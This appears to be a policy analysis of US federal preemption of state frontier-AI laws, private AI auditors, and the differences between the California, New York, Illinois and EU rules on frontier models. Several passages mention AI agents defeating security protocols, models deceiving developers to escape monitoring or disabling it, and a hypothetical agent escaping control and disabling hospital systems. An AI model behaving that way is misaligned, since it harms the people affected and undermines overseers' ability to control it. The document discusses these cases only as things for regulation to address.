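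In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed the framework's urgency, but EPIC thought it offered little protection and did too much to promote dangerous systems.

The policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July relies on conflict preemption. As quoted by Broadband Breakfast, it treats a state law as displaced "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This theory looks weak when applied to frontier safety, because a state law can conflict only with federal requirements that exist, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. A policy statement also lacks the legal force of a regulation.

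Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, and it left alone laws about how people use the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the bill would displace. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but did not explain how this differed from preempting them.

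Members of both parties opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter of 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court.

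### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, after revising the safety part of their draft. Trahan said the act would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people use AI systems, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. The section does not list whistleblower protection, so that part of HB 286 would probably survive.

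This ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it would last longer because the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiry date. Fiefia's objection to a three-year block applies to the draft, not the Act.

The bill does not define "new", which could cover any duty beyond the federal ones or only duties that states create after the Act becomes law. The second reading would spare the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors evidently intend the first, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists those three laws as targets of the clause. However, judges may give more weight to the statute's wording than to a sponsor's summary.

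The bill's ban on state incident-reporting rules also appears broader than its federal duty to report. The federal duty applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The ban refers to incidents involving "an AI model" and to anyone who builds one. On a literal reading, the developer of a smaller model would not have to report incidents to the federal government, and no state could require it to report them. A court might avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which mentions frontier AI. The gap may widen as developers learn to build dangerous capabilities with less computation, because the bill lets the Department of Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it.

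Even this single rulebook would have more than one enforcer. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. States would lose the power to write the rules but keep some power to enforce them, which preserves a little redundancy without much burden on developers.

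### One official who can stop a model

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill comes closest to the ideal of one accountable decision-maker. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The danger must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The procedure has several steps:

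1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. Within ten days, the developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence.
3. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary has to make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
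4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order remains in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

A developer that disobeys could owe $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore stop a model within a day and justify the decision later.

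The Secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Even the President could not. Developers would know whose orders to follow, and the public would know whom to blame. But supporters of several centres worry about a single point of failure. If the Secretary misjudged the danger or did not want to confront an important company, nobody else in the federal government could step in. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. The licensed auditors that the largest developers would have to hire could only refer the danger to the Secretary.

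A state might still be able to order a developer to stop a model, because the rule that makes the Secretary's power exclusive binds only federal officials and section 9(b) does not mention such orders. The developer would probably argue that the order obstructed the federal procedure, and a court would have to decide whether that amounted to a conflict. A clause that expressly preserved a state's emergency power, at least until the Secretary had ruled, would add a second safeguard where mistakes could do the most harm.

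### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a chain of assumptions: that state laws slow AI adoption, that preemption would remove that delay, that faster adoption would make firms more productive, and that the government would collect tax on the gains. If the extra revenue were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion. If state laws did not slow adoption at all, only the $39 billion would remain. Broadband Breakfast points out that the adoption and productivity figures are CCIA's own and that no independent estimate supports them.

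Even if the assumptions are correct, the figure is of little use for judging a single rulebook for frontier AI. Wagener made the estimate eight months before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, and it covers state AI laws in general. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, while Trahan's office gives only three state laws as examples of what section 9 would displace. A hospital or bank deciding whether to adopt AI probably cares more about state rules on privacy, discrimination and medical use, many of which the bill would leave in place. The estimate also measures gains to the federal budget, not developers' savings on compliance. A proper comparison would have to subtract the expected harm from accidents that the displaced laws might have prevented.

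### The floor version and the new Congress

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that turns the FRONTIER Act's ceiling into a floor, so that it would override only less protective state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

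The elections make the House more likely to pass a floor, but it may still not become law. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Jung argued in June, when Republicans controlled both chambers, that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and that will remain true under Democratic majorities. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. None of the speakers at the debate on 1 December was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

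A floor lacks much of what industry wanted from preemption, because it removes the weakest state laws and developers mostly object to the strictest ones. It does set a national minimum, which protects people in states that have no frontier law of their own. This is close to EPIC's position that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A floor also suits state legislators who want to keep writing rules, some of whom are trying to reduce the patchwork themselves. Fiefia, who leads a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Democrat from Vermont, told an interviewer that concern about the patchwork is "why we're coming together".

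With a floor, somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective", and this can be hard. Utah's HB 286, for example, had a 15-day deadline, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but it also included a child protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might find Utah's more protective and let the slower deadline stand, while one who compared them clause by clause would strike down the deadline and keep the rest. Comparing by clause is more precise, but it could leave developers facing a combination of the strictest clauses from every state, which no legislature chose.

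Some rules that protect people also create new risks for them. If a state made developers publish more of their test results, outsiders could check more of the developers' claims, but the results might help someone trying to misuse a model.

Who decides matters as much as the method. Courts are independent of the administration, but they could take years to rule and might rule differently in different parts of the country. A federal agency would be faster, but it would answer to a president, and the current White House has already called Utah's bill "unfixable". If states could certify their own laws, the test would hardly restrain them. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying in the statute that a shorter reporting deadline or a lower threshold for coverage automatically counts as more protective. That would work for numerical rules, but somebody would still have to judge the others,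 such as what an audit must examine, and Trahan has not yet published the text that would specify who decides.

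## The case for licensed private verifiers

Whichever legislature writes the rules, someone has to check whether developers follow them, and few public officials know how to test a frontier model. Supporters of licensed private verifiers want elected officials to set the goals, including how much risk to accept, and competing private firms to check compliance. Private firms can pay for expertise that governments struggle to hire.

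### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop this idea for AI. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably have to buy the service they propose. They think government has a technical deficit, because officials cannot turn broad goals into engineering requirements fast enough. Leaving the requirements to industry creates a democratic deficit, because people whom nobody elected then decide how much safety to trade for faster innovation. The proposal has five steps:

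1. Government sets the outcome. This can be a number, such as the highest acceptable rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and have to demonstrate that their methods achieve the outcome. Government can license several.
3. Government requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, so the regulated companies pay.
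4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises those that break the rules. One that oversees banks might build software to sample their transactions automatically and test their AI systems.
5. Government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set. If a regulator's clients keep missing the target, the regulator has failed even if it followed its own procedures, and government can take away its licence.

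Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools for checking AI systems. They think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries. If those countries recognised one another's tests, a developer might have to pass only once.

The scheme suits activities that fail often enough for government to count the failures. A bank handles millions of transactions, so officials can soon see whether fraud is rising. For frontier models, the most important outcome is avoiding a catastrophe, and several years without one are only weak evidence that a verifier is any good. Government could set a substitute target, such as how reliably a model must refuse to help someone build a biological weapon. But officials would have to choose a test, decide what score is good enough and notice if developers were training their models to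 pass it. These tasks bring back much of the technical deficit. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk is probably one of the harder cases.

### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) over customers' misuse of its models.

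If a criminal used a model to disable a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, a certified developer would have some protection. The developer would probably have none if its own agent attacked the hospital during a test, because no customer would have misused the model. The protection also would not extend to claims under consumer protection or civil rights law.

Ball wants several private bodies because he does not claim to know which kind of oversight works best. They could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. He would have them oversee each company as a whole, since developers change their models almost weekly and a threshold set for one model soon goes out of date. A private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

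Making certification voluntary limits the damage from a badly designed scheme, because developers can stay out of it, but it also lets the most reckless developer stay out. The legal protection would attract few developers if courts rarely held them liable for their customers' misuse anyway. If courts often did, many developers would opt in, but people harmed by that misuse would lose claims they could otherwise have won.

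### What California enacted

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's idea. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI certified by private bodies that the state's attorney general chose. Legislators removed the immunity before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

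The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets California's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria. Under Section 8898.4, developers can operate in the state without hiring a verifier or undergoing an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. But a plaintiff might cite an audit whose warnings the developer ignored.

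From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law to register with the agency first. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not assess their own work and must report any important gaps in the access they received. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the same company during the previous 12 months.

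The law is weaker on what happens after an audit. The auditor must give its report to the audited company but not to the state, which can obtain information if it investigates a complaint. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job-seeking only during the audit, so an auditor can write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

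Some press accounts made the laws sound stronger than they are. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* contradicts section 8898.4. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that SB 813 creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards, but the final text does not create one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version described such a commission, which may explain the mistake.

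California has built only part of a regulatory market. The state sets no safety outcome for developers, and verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. The agency's grounds for suspending a verifier must include false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. None of the listed grounds refers to accidents at companies the verifier approved, although if a verifier missed an obvious danger, the agency could perhaps act against it on grounds of competence.

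OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bills, unsurprisingly, since neither law obliges them to do anything. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's complaint that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security protocols. The order moves the deadline for the verifier criteria up to 1 May 2027 and the deadline for the registry up to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on whether to require an emergency shutdown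 switch and on-site verifiers, who would resemble the embedded evaluators some developers have promised to admit.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) first says that outsiders might write developers' safety plans, but its list of proposals has them verifying the plans. The difference matters because AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing plans they helped write.

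### Verifiers in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act is closer to a regulatory market than California's laws are, because the largest developers would have no choice about hiring a licensed auditor. (The accord that Trump and several technology companies signed at the White House in September also provides for an outside auditor, but it is voluntary.)

The Act's clause against new state audit duties might not block California's two laws, since SB 813 requires nothing of developers and AB 1405 places its duties on auditors. The clause would probably block a later California law that forced developers to admit on-site verifiers, as well as the audit duty in Illinois's frontier law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". What happens to this clause will largely determine which legislature decides what those audits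 cover.

### When the client pays the verifier

The central objection to private verifiers is that their income depends on the companies they check. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier can gain $5 million by being lenient with an important client, and that its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. If *p* is the chance that it loses its licence for being lenient, its expected loss is *p* × $40 million. This is less than the $5 million gain, making leniency profitable, when *p* is below 12.5%.

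The regulator has to catch the verifier more than 12.5% of the time, because catching it does not always lead to revocation. If the regulator revokes the licence in only half the cases it discovers, it has to discover a quarter of all cases. Competition can make deterrence harder. If twice as many verifiers share the same market, each licence might be worth only $20 million, and the chance of losing it would have to exceed 25%.

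Research on credit-rating agencies suggests that this is a real danger. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors used to pay them for this. Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the switch. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

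Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. This is evidence against assuming that competition between verifiers will improve their work. When a company chooses and pays its own verifier, verifiers can compete by being easier to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to remove lenient verifiers, so their case for competition depends on how well those audits work.

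The closest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements and, in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

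The experiment shows that better incentives can make private auditors more honest, but the researchers introduced the changes together, so it is unclear which had the largest effect. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a model's dangerous capabilities, because two competent teams can test the same model in different ways and get different results.

SB 813 lets a verifier accept a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but a verifier that wants to keep the contract still has one, because the company can hire someone else the next year.

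### Three replies and what they require

Defenders of private verification can answer the objection with random assignment, revocation based on outcomes or public funding. The table continues the illustration by showing how some changes would affect the chance of revocation needed to deter leniency.

| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Loss if the regulator acts | Chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
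| Starting case | $5 million | $40 million | 12.5% |
| Twice as many verifiers share the market | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Random assignment reduces the gain | $1 million | $40 million | 2.5% |
| The regulator adds a $60 million fine | $5 million | $100 million | 5% |

If a regulator assigns verifiers to developers at random, a verifier cannot win repeat business by pleasing its client. The regulator needs a pool of competent verifiers, up-to-date information about their conflicts of interest and enough technical knowledge to match them to models. It also has to set the fees, because a developer that cannot choose its verifier cannot bargain over the price. Random assignment would remove most of the competition for clients, though the regulator could keep some by giving more work to verifiers with better records. Because there are only a few frontier developers, each would often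 work with the same verifiers, and could still influence their staff by offering them future jobs.

Under outcome-based revocation, a verifier loses its licence when the companies it approved produce bad outcomes, even if its paperwork is in order. The regulator has to measure those outcomes and separate carelessness from bad luck. When disasters are rare, the threat of losing a licence may be too remote to deter lenient audits. If a lenient audit has only a 2% chance of leading to a visible accident, and the regulator acts only after accidents, the licence would have to be worth more than $250 million to outweigh a $5 million gain from leniency. The regulator could act earlier by counting smaller failures, such as dangerous behaviour that a verifier missed and somebody else found. It also has to be willing to revoke licences. If only three firms can test frontier models, closing one might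 leave developers unable to get the audits that the law requires.

Public funding would remove the direct financial link between developers and verifiers. Government could charge developers a levy and pay the verifiers from it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose with their pooled fund. The regulator would need the power to collect the levy and enough skill to recognise good audits, without which it might choose the cheapest. Verifiers would also have a reason to please the government. An agency that had publicly praised a developer might not welcome a critical report, and a legislature could leave the system underfunded by cutting its budget.

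All three replies depend on somebody repeating part of the verifiers' work. In the starting case, if a repeat test exposes a lenient audit half the time and the regulator then always revokes the licence, the regulator would have to repeat a little over a quarter of the audits to deter leniency. With the $60 million fine, it would have to repeat only a little over a tenth. That would save the regulator considerable work compared with testing every model itself, which is the best argument for private verifiers. But whoever repeats the tests must be at least as skilled as the verifiers and have the same access to the models.

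California has not yet planned for this much capacity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor programme, which would mainly have enrolled auditors and received complaints about them. The federal draft of June 2026 gave CAISI $100 million a year. A small state office can keep a register on the lower budget, but it probably cannot tell whether a specialist firm has tested a frontier model properly.

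Licensed verifiers reduce the work a capable central body has to do, but they don't remove the need for one. They also leave open how many authorities should issue the licences. If each state issued its own licences and accepted those of other states, a developer could hire a verifier licensed by the state with the weakest checks. States that wanted to recognise one another's licences would therefore first have to agree on a minimum standard for revoking them.

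## Whether separate lawmakers arrive at the same rules

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers that are similar enough to compare clause by clause. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The EU's AI Act covers many of the same companies.

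The case for a single rulebook would be strengthened if separate lawmakers passed contradictory laws and weakened if they passed identical ones. However, if the laws were identical, Congress could learn from only one approach.

### Four laws side by side

The state columns below follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column follows the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not roll back anything already in force.

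| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
| What harm counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society; no figure |
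| Documents | Safety framework, report with each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus an ownership statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly ownership statement | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Audits | None | None | Independent compliance audit every year | No yearly audit; the provider must test the model, and the AI Office can test it too |
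| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for ownership statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 2 August 2025 for duties; 2 August 2026 for fines; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began |
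| Enforcer | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency also receives reports | AI Office; the Commission imposes fines |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a "core regulatory template". A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects the model's weights. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Developers can include the report that accompanies a new model in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns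 allow and keep the full text for five years.

The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must prepare the documents in the table, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold for high-impact capabilities. These duties also apply to companies based outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

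The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. None of the three state laws includes a power to withdraw a model. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also had sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

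The maximum fines differ greatly. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while each of the three states could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation.

### How the wording travelled

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company documents. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

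California then made publishing a framework compulsory through SB 53. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but added that not all of them were reporting enough. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before it deploys a model, but omits the most demanding promise from Seoul, to hold a dangerous model back. The state can enforce that promise if the developer's own framework includes it, so a vaguer framework gives the state less to enforce.

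The definition of a catastrophe shows how the wording changed on the way:

1. Anthropic's 2023 policy described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. The Seoul commitments referred to "severe risks" and left each company to choose its own thresholds.
3. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage.
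4. New York's first RAISE bill used 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.
5. SB 53 used more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
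6. New York's rewritten act and Illinois's SB 315 repeat that definition almost word for word.

An accident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under all three state laws but would fall far short of the examples in Anthropic's original policy. Legislators borrowed the concept from the companies but set a much lower threshold.

California and New York borrowed from each other. New York's legislature passed its first bill in June 2025, before California finished SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that SB 53 resembled the New York bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that California also drew on a report by an expert group Newsom had convened after his veto. New York's governor then negotiated a rewrite, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's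 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

That rewrite leaves little doubt that New York copied from California. California's legislature had found that its state leads the world in AI thanks to its companies and its "remarkable public and private universities". New York's findings make the same claim for New York and also describe its universities as remarkable.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had presented the bill as a blueprint for other states. Advocacy groups may also have brought its text to Illinois. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among SB 53's sponsors, and CBS News quoted the Secure AI Project's policy director in a November report on Illinois's law, SB 315. This does not prove that the group helped draft the Illinois law, but it is plausible.

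### Copied gaps

The states' rules converged partly because New York weakened its own. The first RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing any model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version also required developers to report incidents such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, and banned retaliation against employees who raised concerns. The rewritten act has no ban on release and no section on employees.

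It also takes its definition of a "critical safety incident" from California, which counts theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If criminals stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would probably not have to report the theft to any of the three states. This is a serious weakness, because the best time to warn the authorities is before the thieves use the model.

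All three laws also leave a gap in their penalties. They require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their main penalty clauses cover only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under these clauses.

If the states had drafted their laws independently, at least one might have avoided these mistakes. The federal drafters did change the first one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not require actual harm before an incident became reportable. But the draft did not cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which all three state laws include if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

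### One incident, several clocks

The laws differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, a large developer discovers that its model, working as an agent for a customer, has escaped its controls and disabled a Dublin hospital's computers. A patient has died, and the agent is still active in other hospitals. Assume that the laws have not changed since 2026 and that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines that depend on the harm.

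| Latest time | Recipient | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 9 a.m. | An appropriate police or public safety authority, under all three state laws | A warning about the imminent danger |
| Wednesday 8 March | AI Office, if the damage to critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible | A first report under the Code |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office; Illinois's agency and attorney general | The date, a short description and the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident |
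| Saturday 11 March | AI Office, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | A first report, unless already filed |
| Thursday 16 March | AI Office, because of the death | A first report, unless already filed |
| Tuesday 21 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Essentially the same report as in New York and Illinois |

The death happened in Ireland, but none of the state definitions requires the harm to occur in that state. New York's act applies if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model there, even in part.

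A developer can meet every deadline by preparing one short report for the states and a longer one for the AI Office by Wednesday. This adds work for the people who understand the incident while they are also trying to stop it, but the extra work is modest compared with the harm. The states let developers amend their reports later. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

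The starting points of the reporting deadlines may cause more trouble than their lengths. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses that test too, but also counts from when the developer firmly concludes that one has occurred. If engineers had seen strong signs of the attack on Friday evening and confirmed it on Monday, Illinois could argue that the report was due on Monday evening.

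Different incidents trigger different reporting deadlines. If thieves copied the weights without hurting anyone, the Code would require a report within five days, but the states probably would not require one. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the states would require a report even if nobody had been harmed. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harmful results, so the EU deadline might not apply. No single set of rules is the strictest for every incident, so a company cannot rely on following just one.

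The recipients do not automatically share what they learn. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include other states. California and Illinois allow sharing with their own officials, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means agencies of the same state. All three laws would let a developer report under an equivalent federal rule if the state approved it, but no such federal system exists yet, and none of the laws accepts a report made to another state.

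### Whether the strictest place sets the rule

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), argues that the EU can set standards for the rest of the world without anyone's consent. This happens when its market is too valuable to leave and a company finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to keep two versions of its product. Political scientists had already described a similar "California effect", named after the state's rules on car emissions. In a second form of the Brussels effect, other governments copy the EU's law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought both forms likely for parts of the AI Act, but they wrote before EU lawmakers had settled the duties for general-purpose models.

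Some duties on frontier developers fit Bradford's theory well. A company can hardly run a laxer safety programme for Texas than for Illinois, since residents of both states use the same model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls Illinois's yearly audit of developers' internal controls the first such requirement in the United States. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, so Californians will be able to read it even though California does not require an audit. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will probably spread in the same way, because a developer that has written a report for New York has little reason to wait another twelve days before sending it to California.

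There is less evidence that other legislatures copy the EU. None of the three states adopted its lower training threshold or its fines based on turnover. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would however have shielded developers from liability for some critical harms, and a developer could have met its conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. But SB 315, the bill that Illinois enacted in July, accepts only federal rules as a substitute.

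Companies can also offer different products in different markets. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and Apple delayed its AI features there, and both blamed European regulation. These disputes were mainly about privacy and competition law, but they show that a developer can respond to a strict rule by offering Europeans less. Withholding a new feature from one region is much easier than limiting a safety test to one region, because a company performs the test once for everyone.

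The strictest proposal does not always prevail. SB 1047 was tougher than SB 53, and Newsom vetoed it. New York replaced its own tougher bill with California's text. Utah's HB 286 shared SB 53's thresholds and deadline but still failed. The first version to become law set the pattern, perhaps because it was mild enough to get signed, and Illinois then added an audit requirement. Counting only the three enacted laws also makes convergence look stronger than it is, because it leaves out every bill that failed. According to Tam's *United States*, Connecticut chose a narrower law about internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

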